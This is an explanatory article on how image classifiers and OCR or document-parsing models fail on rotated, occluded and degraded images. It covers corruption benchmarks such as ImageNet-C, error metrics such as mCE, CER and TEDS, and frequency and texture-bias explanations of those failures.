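# How Image Recognition Fails on Rotated, Hidden and Degraded Input

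## What does a recogniser do with an image, and what counts as degraded input?

An image recogniser is a computer program that converts a picture into a label or text. For example, an image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories, and a document reader transcribes the writing on a page. Nearly all current recognisers are neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on example images until the program's answers match the known ones. Developers usually report clean accuracy, the share of undamaged test images that a model gets right. Clean accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the model works when somebody tilts the camera, covers part of the object or takes the picture in bad light.

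The first example image is a photograph of a Tibetan terrier on a lawn, and the correct label is the breed. The second is a till receipt with four items and the line TOTAL 18.60.

### From a photograph to a label

A computer stores the terrier photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across this grid, using the same weights at every position. Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020) explain the arithmetic for beginners in *CNN Explainer*. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds a learned constant. The results form a new grid, called an activation map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. The network then replaces negative values with zero, which lets a stack of layers represent patterns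 that a single weighted sum cannot. Pooling layers shrink the maps. Filters in early layers respond to edges, and those in later layers respond to larger parts, such as car headlights or, in this picture, perhaps a dog's eyes.

The last layer produces one score per category, and a function called softmax rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The category with the highest number becomes the label. Because the numbers add up to one for any picture, even if a photograph is too dark to show anything, an ordinary classifier still labels it as a breed, vehicle or household object.

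The other common design is the vision transformer, adapted from language models by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, which gives N = HW/P² patches. With 16-pixel patches, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The model multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest standard version), then adds a second list, the position embedding, that marks where the patch came from. An extra learned entry, the classification token, goes at the front of the sequence. The sequence then passes through layers of attention, which update each entry with a weighted mixture of all the entries, using weights computed from their content. Even in the first layer, a patch of ear can draw on a patch of tail,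 whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. After the last layer, the model derives the label from the classification token.

The two designs differ in how much image structure engineers build into them. Every layer of a convolutional network takes into account which pixels are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the transformer's position embeddings start with no information about where the patches lie, so the model has to learn all spatial relations between patches from examples. That takes a lot of data. When trained only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, their transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers matched or beat the convolutional networks, and the best reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet.

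### From a page to text

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of text into characters. Document parsing goes further and recovers a page's text, tables, formulas and reading order. The older way to do either is a pipeline of separate models. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report*, describe a typical one from the Chinese company Baidu, and the receipt would pass through it like this:

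1. An optional preprocessing step estimates which way up the page is and turns it upright. A second model flattens curved or creased paper.
2. A text detector marks the regions that contain writing.
3. A small classifier checks each line and rights any that are upside down or rotated.
4. A recognition model converts each line image into characters.

For whole documents, the same toolkit also analyses the layout to separate paragraphs from tables, formulas and pictures, and finally assembles the pieces into a structured file. Two of the four steps listed are wholly or partly for correcting orientation, because the final recognition model works best on upright lines.

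A pipeline is weak where one stage passes its output to the next. If the detector misses the line with the total, no later stage can restore it. *Qianfan-OCR* (2026) also describes a loss of visual context, because the recognition model receives only a cropped strip. Suppose a smudge makes the 6 in 18.60 look like an 8. The four item prices would show which digit is right, but they are in other strips.

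A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It converts the whole page into lists of numbers, much as a vision transformer does, and then writes the transcript piece by piece, with no handovers between stages. Each piece depends on both the image and the text already written, so the model can replace an illegible word with a likely continuation. The result is invented text, which is fluent but has no support in the image. *MDPBench* (2026) repeats a warning from the developers of the parser MonkeyOCR that pipelines accumulate errors from their many tools, while models that process a full page at once may be slow and may hallucinate because of the long context.

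Some vision-language models are general assistants, and others are specialist parsers built only for documents. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) uses the term "decoupled" for a compromise that analyses the layout first and then has a vision-language model read the content, which keeps some of the control of a pipeline. All these designs are in current use. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) compares 58 models released up to September 2026, including 13 multi-stage parsers, 19 specialist parsers that go straight from page to text, and 26 general vision-language models.

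### When the image changes and the answer does not

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given in use. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) defines the kind relevant to damaged pictures as a change in P(X), the distribution of images X, while P(Y|X), the relation between an image and its correct label Y, stays the same. A terrier photographed through fog is still a terrier, and a receipt for 18.60 still has that total after it is creased. Researchers can therefore damage the images in a test set and keep the original labels.

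The definition has limits, because rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees changes the right answer to 9. Heavy damage can also destroy the information altogether, so that no reader could give the answer in the key. Human reviewers for *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* judged 83 of its 1,475 photographed or recompressed pages very difficult to read.

Whether an image counts as shifted also depends on the training set. ImageNet's photographs are mostly clean, so blur was new to a network trained on them, and ImageNet-C, the standard test of artificial damage, relies on this. Li and colleagues found similar blur, noise and compression in LAION, a huge collection of web images, so the same blurred terrier may not be a shift for a model trained on LAION.

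### Four families of damage

Geometric damage moves pixels. It includes rotation, skew (the slant of a page fed crookedly into a scanner or photographed from one side) and warping, as when a receipt curls. Rotation by an angle θ followed by a shift sends the point (u, v), measured from the centre, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,  v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

When software rotates an image, the new coordinates rarely fall exactly on the pixel grid, so it blends neighbouring values. It also has to fill the empty corners, often with black. Even a pure rotation therefore alters pixel values a little.

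Occlusion occurs when something covers part of an object or text but leaves the rest of the image intact. If a ball hides a terrier's muzzle, the recogniser can still use the ears, coat and legs. A thumb over the total on a receipt is worse, because one digit can't be predicted from another, so the total can only be recovered by adding up the prices.

Signal damage changes pixel values without moving anything in the image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) simulates fifteen kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and gives an everyday cause for most of them. Gaussian noise can appear in low light. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, a scatter of wrong-coloured pixels, can come from bit errors. Motion blur occurs when the camera moves quickly, and frost forms on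 a cold lens. JPEG compression leaves artefacts when it discards detail to save space. One of the fifteen, an elastic stretching of small regions, moves pixels and so belongs with the geometric family.

Real images often combine several of these kinds of damage. Someone photographs a receipt at an angle under a lamp, which adds skew, a shadow and glare, and then sends it through a messaging service that compresses it. If the receipt was on a screen, the photograph may also show moiré, wavy bands caused by interference between the camera's pixel grid and the screen's. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* tests every page in three versions: clean, damaged by software, and degraded by a real process, which could be a phone camera, a photocopier and camera, a photographed screen or social-media compression. Averaged over the 58 models, scores out of 100 fell by 3.34 points on the simulated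 version and by 11.61 on the real one. The benchmark does not match the two versions for severity, so the gap cannot show that combining kinds of damage causes the extra loss. It does show that a small loss under simulated damage is weak evidence of how a model will handle a phone photograph. One parser, MinerU2.5-Pro, read a list of ingredients correctly on the clean and simulated versions of a menu, but left out the word "Hazelnut" when given a photograph of the creased page taken at an angle.

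### Average case, worst case and attack

"How robust is this classifier?" can mean at least three things, and the answers differ widely. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. Draw a corruption c at random from the kinds that occur in practice, apply it to a random test image x with label y, and ask how often the classifier f is still right:

E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y ).

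Under a stricter measure, an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all the damage tested within a set range. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured both average and worst-case accuracy for the same convolutional networks. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. They drew a transformation at random to measure the average, and tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts on each image to find the worst case.

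| Test set | Clean accuracy | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten categories) | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |

Accuracy falls even when shifting an image pushes none of it out of the frame. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with padding, so that nothing was lost, worst-case accuracy was lower still than without padding, at 15.38%.

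The two columns suit different purposes. The 63% is the relevant figure for a person who uploads one slightly crooked snapshot of the terrier. A camera on a moving vehicle records the same object in many poses, so the worst case can occur without an attacker. Trying only ten random transformations, instead of all 775, and keeping the worst already brought ImageNet accuracy down to 47.83%.

Unlike damage from cameras or weather, a crafted attack targets a particular model's weak points. The attacker typically uses the classifier's own responses to compute a tiny change δ to the pixel values, tailored to that model and picture. Researchers measure the lowest accuracy that any δ below a set size can cause. They disagree about how closely errors under crafted attacks are related to errors on degraded input. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer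 and colleagues (2019) argue from theory and experiment that errors under random noise and errors under crafted attacks have the same cause, so progress on one should bring progress on the other. Engstrom and colleagues found little sign of that for rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, training against pixel attacks changed accuracy under random transformations from 60.93% to 58.33% and worst-case accuracy from 2.80% to 6.02%. On MNIST, worst-case accuracy fell from 26.02% to 1.20%. A classifier's accuracy under crafted attacks is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on rotated photographs, though the link may hold for damage that changes pixel values rather than moving them.

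### Invariance, equivariance and the habits of photographers

A recogniser is invariant to a transformation if its output stays the same when the input is transformed. It should still label the terrier a terrier when the dog moves to the left of the frame. A recogniser is equivariant if its output changes in a way that matches the change in the input. If the receipt turns by ten degrees, a text detector's boxes around the lines should turn by ten degrees too. For a transformation T, invariance is f(T(x)) = f(x) and equivariance is f(T(x)) = T(f(x)).

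Convolution applies the same filter at every position, so it is equivariant to shifts, meaning that when a dog moves in the image, its activation map moves with it. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show how this could make a network's label invariant to shifts. Shifting the image only rearranges a filter's responses, so their sum over all positions stays the same, and a label based on such sums would too. This argument fails for real networks because they subsample, keeping only every second response or fewer to save computation. If a filter responds only when an eye is exactly centred, the network may keep that response when the eye is at an even-numbered pixel but lose it when the eye moves one pixel over. In some of their tests, a one-pixel change altered the network's top answer for close to 30% of images.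 Ordinary convolution offers no such guarantee for rotation even in theory, though special layers such as group convolutions can add one.

Networks must learn from training examples any invariance that their architecture does not supply. Azulay and Weiss distinguish full invariance, which holds for any pattern, from partial invariance, which holds only for patterns like those in the training set, and their evidence suggests that networks learn the partial kind. Because people frame their subjects when they take photographs, nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are centred close-ups of the face, and a network can reach zero training error without learning to recognise a small dog in a corner. When the researchers pasted test pictures into a larger frame at close to the usual size, a one-pixel change altered the network's answer about 10% of the time. When the pictures were less than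 half that size, it altered the more modern networks' answers about 30% of the time.

Their measurements concern position and size. Extending the finding to tilt is an inference, but it is consistent with the ImageNet results of Engstrom and colleagues. Standard ImageNet training includes random crops, which vary an object's position, but no rotations. Random rotations alone lowered the network's accuracy by eight percentage points, compared with under three for random shifts alone. When Engstrom and colleagues removed the random crops from training, worst-case accuracy under shifts fell from 60.42% to 45.17%. Document parsers similarly depend on their training examples. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that parsers trained only to reproduce annotated pages often perform noticeably worse on page templates outside their training data.

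## How is robustness to damaged images measured?

To measure robustness, researchers need damaged images with known correct answers and a rule for turning errors into a score. For image classifiers the historical standard is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. Software applies their fifteen corruptions, at all five severities, to each of ImageNet's validation photographs, which gives 75 damaged versions. The corruptions fall into four groups:

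- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The software varies the damage where possible, for example by giving each photograph a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the fifteen corruptions, because a network fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They supply four others, including Gaussian blur and rain or mud spattered on the lens, for researchers who want to tune a method before testing it on the fifteen.

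### Corruption error

Write E(s,c) for a network's error rate, the share of images whose top label is wrong, under corruption c at severity s. Write A(s,c) for the error rate of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on the same images. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)].

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen values, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

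The corruption error divides a model's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet's error rate, averaged over the five severities, was 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise. The division also gives mistakes on easier corruptions more weight, so one extra percentage point of error adds about 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness but only about 1.1 for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference would work. With a reference that was always wrong, mCE would be the average error rate.

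A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean photographs will usually make fewer on damaged ones too, so a low mCE may only reflect better accuracy in general. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's clean error at every severity:

Relative CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c) − 5 E(clean)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c) − 5 A(clean)].

The two scores can rank networks in opposite orders. The error rates in this example are invented, and they are the same for all fifteen corruptions to keep the arithmetic short.

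| Invented error rates | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 40% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 400 |
| Model A | 30% | 50% | 57% | 64% | 71% | 78% | 320 |
| Model B | 15% | 35% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 300 |

Model A has an mCE of 320/400, or 80%, and model B has a better mCE of 300/400, or 75%. For the relative score, the reference network's sum is 400 − 200 = 200. Model A's is 320 − 150 = 170, which gives 85%, and model B's is 300 − 75 = 225, which gives 112.5%. Model B makes fewer mistakes overall but loses more accuracy when the images are damaged.

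Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same pattern in real networks. VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better general accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE, and that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. This did not hold for every newer design. ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with a similar clean error (22.9%), had a relative mCE of 88.6, and the larger ResNeXt-101 had one of 80.1.

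The relative score also has a weakness, because it can make an inaccurate network look robust. A network that guessed at random would be about as wrong on clean images as on damaged ones, so its relative score would be close to zero, which looks excellent. AlexNet classified only 56.5% of clean photographs correctly, so it had less accuracy to lose than ResNet-50, which classified 76.1% correctly. Some of ResNet-50's apparent fragility may come from that difference, so it seems safest to read the relative score alongside the clean error.

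### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion test, ImageNet-P, to measure the kind of instability that Azulay and Weiss found, in which a tiny change to the picture alters the answer. It turns each validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the last. In one sequence, for example, a terrier might move left by one pixel per frame. The ten kinds of change include noise, blur, brightness, shifts, small rotations, tilts and scale.

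The flip probability is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames for which the network's top label differs. In the noise sequences, the frames do not follow one another in time, so each is compared with the clean first frame. The flip rate is the network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten kinds of change. In the rotation sequences, AlexNet changed its answer 13.1% of the time. ResNet-50's flip rate there was 52%, so it changed its answer about 6.8% of the time.

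A network can have a low flip rate and still be wrong, since one that labels every frame of a terrier video "tabby cat" never changes its answer. ResNet-18 had a better mean corruption error than VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9) but a worse mean flip rate (72.8 against 66.9).

Of the two tests, only ImageNet-P rotates images, and only by small amounts. None of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions puts an object in front of the subject, although snow and frost obscure parts of the view. A good mCE is therefore no evidence that a classifier can recognise a terrier that is upside down or half hidden by a ball.

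### The mix of severities and corruptions

An mCE gives the five severities equal weight, but the damage in a particular use may be mostly mild or mostly severe. In the invented example, model B is 15 points better than model A at severity 1 and 7 points worse at severity 5. Someone choosing between them would need to know which severity is closer to the damage in their own pictures.

The steps between severities are also somewhat arbitrary. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) measured how much each corruption visibly changes an image. On its scale, all of ImageNet-C's defocus-blurred images fell between 0.2 and 0.8, so the test misses very slight and very strong blur, which can bias results, according to the paper. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the damage often obscures the object,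 so errors at that level may be a poor measure of the classifier.

Some papers define mCE differently. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) calculates it from only severities 2 and 5, without dividing by AlexNet's errors. The paper states that its values are not directly comparable with published ones.

The choice of corruptions also matters because some of the fifteen are so alike that a network that resists one will tend to resist another. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) found that the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation overlap the most. A method that helps against blur can therefore improve several of the fifteen scores at once, while one that helps with brightness may improve little else. The paper tested networks whose developers had used ImageNet-C as a benchmark, and these networks were more robust to blur than to changes in brightness.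 Li and colleagues designed LAION-C for models whose web training images already contain such corruptions.

### Counting errors in text

A transcript can be nearly right, so scores for document readers count how much of it is wrong. Most start from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The character error rate (CER) divides that number by the length of the true text:

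CER = (replacements + deletions + insertions) / characters in the true text.

The word error rate does the same with whole words. The normalised edit distance divides the Levenshtein distance by the length of the true text or the output, whichever is longer. All three are zero for a perfect transcript, and lower is better.

The receipt's last line, TOTAL 18.60, has eleven characters, counting the space. Suppose one model reads it as TOTAL 118.80, and another gets the amount right but adds a sentence that is not on the receipt.

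| Output | Edits | CER | Word error rate | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOTAL 118.80 | 2 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| TOTAL 18.60 THANK YOU FOR SHOPPING WITH US | 31 | 31/11 = 2.82 | 6/2 = 3.00 | 31/42 = 0.74 |

CER has no upper limit because a model can insert any amount of text, whereas the normalised edit distance can't exceed 1. Neither measure accounts for what the characters mean, so the first output gets a much better score even though it overstates the customer's charge by 100.20.

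Papers define normalised edit distance differently. *Infinity Parser* (2025) describes dividing the edit distance by the length of the target text alone. In *Real5-OmniDocBench*, a test on printed and rephotographed pages, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) print the formula as one minus the distance, which would make higher values better. Their composite score then subtracts the result from one again. Taken literally, this would reward errors, so the printed formula appears to be reversed.

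Even the word "character" is ambiguous. Moe and Roald (2026), in *Stringalign*, point out that a computer can store Å as one code or as two, a plain A followed by a ring. If the true text uses one form and the output the other, a tool that doesn't first convert both to the same form will count two errors in a perfect reading. Tools also differ in how they divide text into words, and splitting at spaces doesn't work for many Asian scripts. Error rates from different tools are therefore not directly comparable.

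### Tables and formulas

Plain edit distance works badly for tables, because the same table can have many different descriptions in code, and because a number in the wrong column is a serious error even if every digit is correct. Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, proposed tree-edit-distance-based similarity, or TEDS. It treats a table as a tree, in which the table branches into a header and a body, those branch into rows, and the rows branch into cells. Adding or removing any node costs 1. Replacing one cell with another costs 1 if they span different numbers of rows or columns, and otherwise the normalised edit distance between their texts. Then

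TEDS = 1 − (total cost of the edits) / (number of nodes in the larger tree).

Suppose the receipt's items form a table with a header row and four item rows, each with a name and a price. The tree has 18 nodes: the table, its header and body, five rows and ten cells. If a model leaves out one item, its tree lacks three nodes (a row and two cells), and TEDS is 1 − 3/18, or 0.83. If it misreads one digit of a four-character price, TEDS is 1 − 0.25/18, or 0.99.

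Zhong and colleagues compared TEDS with an older measure that only checks whether neighbouring cells match exactly. In one example, they shifted 90% of the cells in the first row out of line. The older score was still 80.3%, while TEDS fell to 34.9%. In another, they gave each character a 10% chance of being wrong. The older score fell to 19.1%, while TEDS stayed at 93.2%.

Formulas present a similar difficulty. Parsers write them in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which different code can produce the same picture. *Image Over Text* (2024) gives the example of a correctly read equation that gets an edit distance of 0.571 only because the answer key uses a different command for its brackets. The paper's alternative, character detection matching (CDM), compares the pictures:

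1. Software draws both formulas, giving each symbol its own colour so that it can find the symbol's position.
2. A matching algorithm pairs the symbols of the two drawings by identity, position and order.
3. The software discards pairs in which the symbols differ or their positions do not fit the rest of the formula.
4. The score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of valid pairs, FP the predicted symbols without a partner and FN the true symbols without one.

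If a model misreads one symbol out of ten, the score is 18/20, or 0.9. *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025) found formulas with misplaced superscripts or subscripts that CDM had scored as perfect. It also notes that CDM weights all symbol errors equally, although some change the meaning of a formula and others hardly matter.

### The "Overall" score

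Leaderboards for document parsing usually rank models by one composite number, most often from OmniDocBench, a collection of varied pages that Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *OmniDocBench*, introduced. In its current form the score is

Overall = [100 × (1 − text edit distance) + CDM + TEDS] / 3,

with CDM and TEDS on a scale of 0 to 100. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) lists results on version 1.6 of the benchmark, which has 1,651 pages. One parser, Logics-Parsing-v2, has a text edit distance of 0.0410, a CDM of 95.65 and a TEDS of 88.42. Its three parts are therefore 95.90, 95.65 and 88.42, which average to about 93.3.

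The composite omits reading order, the sequence in which a parser puts the blocks of a page. Logics-Parsing-v2 has a reading-order edit distance of 0.137, or 86.3 on the same scale, and including it as a fourth part would lower the average to about 91.6. The "Overall" in *Dr. DocBench* (2026) does include reading order, and for each page it averages only the parts that are present, so "Overall" scores on different benchmarks may measure different things. OmniDocBench also doesn't score headers, footers, page numbers, footnotes or captions, because parsers handle them inconsistently.

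*P2TPO* (2026) explains that version 1.6 pools the text edits within each page and then averages across pages. A short notice therefore counts as much as a dense newspaper page.

### Rare total failures

Document readers sometimes fail completely, returning nothing, switching language or repeating a phrase until they reach their length limit. A few such pages can dominate an average. In *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents*, Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues (2026) ran ten systems on 315 pages and summarized the results in several ways. PaddleOCR-VL, a small specialist parser, had a median character error rate (CER) of 0.124 and a mean of 0.634. Five pages with a CER above 1 caused most of the difference. Capping each page's CER at 1 lowered the mean to 0.260, which implies that those five pages had an average CER of about 25. The same cap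 moved another parser, dots.ocr, from eighth place to fifth.

The mean error rate makes PaddleOCR-VL look bad on every page, and the median hides its failures, so Alsubhi and colleagues also counted pages with an obvious output problem. These made up 9.5% of pages for PaddleOCR-VL and 7.0% for dots.ocr. The error rates need some caution because they measure agreement with reference transcripts written by another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and nobody checked most of those transcripts against the pages.

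Some researchers remove failures before they compute the average. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) excludes refusals, repetition, empty output and other complete failures from its text scores and reports them separately. Nearly all the models it tested failed on at most 4 of 2,000 English documents, but one, Gemma4-E2B, failed on 29.6% of the Chinese ones, so its Chinese text scores cover only the rest. Excluding failures can raise a score. In Alsubhi and colleagues' test of 35 English formulas, the OCR system Surya returned nothing for three, and its score was 0.870 without those three and 0.795 with them counted as zero.

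Small errors with large consequences can also barely change an average score. On a page of Arabic mathematics, Surya and the parser olmOCR 2 both scored 0.993 despite replacing an Arabic variable with a Latin letter, because the variable was one unit among more than a hundred. One alternative is to test for specific facts. *Infinity Parser* describes olmOCR-Bench, which replaces edit distance with simple, automated pass-or-fail checks on each page. For the receipt, a check could test whether the transcript contains the total 18.60.

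## Why do noise, blur and bad weather mislead image classifiers?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why classifiers misread noisy, blurred or foggy photographs. They concern how fine the lost detail is, what visual evidence networks learn to rely on, the averages a network stores after training, and the list of numbers from which it derives a label. All four can be partly true because they describe different stages between the pixels and the label.

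### Coarse and fine detail

The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Waves of low spatial frequency change slowly and carry the image's broad layout, such as a dark dog on a pale lawn. Waves of high frequency change every few pixels and carry fine detail, such as the hairs of the dog's coat. The power of a wave is the square of its amplitude. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, while white noise, which alters every pixel independently, has the same average power at all frequencies.

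Suppose one row of pixels in the terrier photograph contains a broad wave 32 pixels long and a fine wave 4 pixels long. The amplitudes in this table, in grey levels, are invented.

| | Broad wave | Fine wave |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude in the clean photograph | 40 | 4 |
| Typical amplitude of the noise at that frequency | 8 | 8 |
| Clean amplitude divided by noise | 5 | 0.5 |
| Amplitude after blur | 39 | 0 |

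The noise is equally strong in both columns, but the broad wave is five times as strong as the noise and the fine wave only half as strong. The blur in the last row replaces each pixel with the average of four neighbouring pixels. These span one full cycle of the fine wave, so its light and dark parts cancel, but the broad wave hardly changes over that distance. Noise therefore hides the dog's coat and blur removes it, while the dog's outline survives both. Fog instead adds a smooth, pale layer over the whole scene, so it mainly changes the low frequencies.

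In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured which spatial frequencies each corruption changes. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to the small CIFAR-10 photographs, subtracted each clean image from its damaged version, and averaged the spectra of the differences. Noise was spread evenly over the frequencies, many of the blurs mainly changed the high ones, and fog and contrast mainly changed the low ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) repeats the measurement for fog on a logarithmic scale, which shows smaller changes at high frequencies too. Fog is therefore a low-frequency corruption only in the sense that it changes low frequencies more than high ones.

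Classifiers can use a great deal of fine detail, so losing it can reduce their accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with the low frequencies removed. A person could see almost nothing in these pictures, but the networks reached about 50% accuracy. When the photographs kept only their lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

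Yin and colleagues then drew sensitivity maps. They added one wave pattern of fixed strength to a set of test photographs, recorded the network's error rate, and repeated this for each frequency and direction. A network with ordinary training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest ones.

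If frequency explains the errors, training on noise should help against noise and hurt on fog and contrast. Ford and colleagues had already noticed such a trade-off, and the accuracies that Yin and colleagues report for CIFAR-10-C mostly fit the prediction:

| Damage | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57% | 80% |
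| Motion blur | 81% | 77% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% |

Motion blur is an exception, since performance on it got slightly worse. On ImageNet, training with noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% but lowered it under fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

Adding noise to the training images may change more than a network's use of frequencies. In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues filtered either the high or the low frequencies out of every image before it reached the network. On ImageNet, removing high frequencies raised accuracy under frosted-glass blur from 41.9% to 60.0% and lowered it under fog to 40.3%. Removing low frequencies lowered accuracy under the blur to 34.6% and raised it under fog to 64.6%. Because the filter directly controls which frequencies reach the network, this is good evidence that frequency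 causes part of the effect.

Frequency does not fully explain why damaged images mislead classifiers, because two kinds of damage with matching spectra can have very different effects. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy under the heaviest real fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but not low ones, because photographs carry most of their information at low frequencies.

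Later work makes it doubtful that a general preference for coarse detail protects a network. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. How much accuracy a network kept when a filter left only the low frequencies was not meaningfully correlated with its robustness. Networks that could recognise at least a few images from high frequencies alone tended to be more robust, although the gains levelled off, and even the strongest of them recognised only 9% of images that way. The robustness score averages results on many corruptions and a set of naturally difficult photographs, so gains on noise and losses on fog could cancel out. The finding is therefore compatible with the trade-off that Yin and colleagues describe.

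All these experiments used convolutional networks. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that which frequencies a model is sensitive to depends on its architecture, training method and dataset, so a sensitivity map for ResNet-50 may not describe a vision transformer. For vision-language models, *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports that the wording of the text prompt changes which frequencies the attention layers pass on, and that most of what they pass on is in the middle of the range. The prompt could therefore affect how well a model interprets a blurred photograph.

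### Texture and shape

A second explanation comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), who argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks (CNNs) learn from photographs to identify objects mainly by surface texture, such as fur, and much less by overall shape. Noise and blur spoil texture sooner than outlines, so such a network would lose the information it relies on most.

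To test the idea, Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each with the shape of one category and the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. For an image of a cat with an elephant's skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with a score of 63.9%. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape, compared with 17.2% of VGG-16's and 95.9% of people's.

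A network may not need to learn shapes to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of most objects. The correct label was still among its top five answers for 70.0% of the photographs.

They then built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A dog keeps its outline and its label, but its surface may consist of brushstrokes, so texture no longer predicts the category. After ResNet-50 was trained on these images, 81% of its answers to the cue-conflict test matched the shape. Training it on both stylised and ordinary photographs lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. It improved on 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which had been in the training data.

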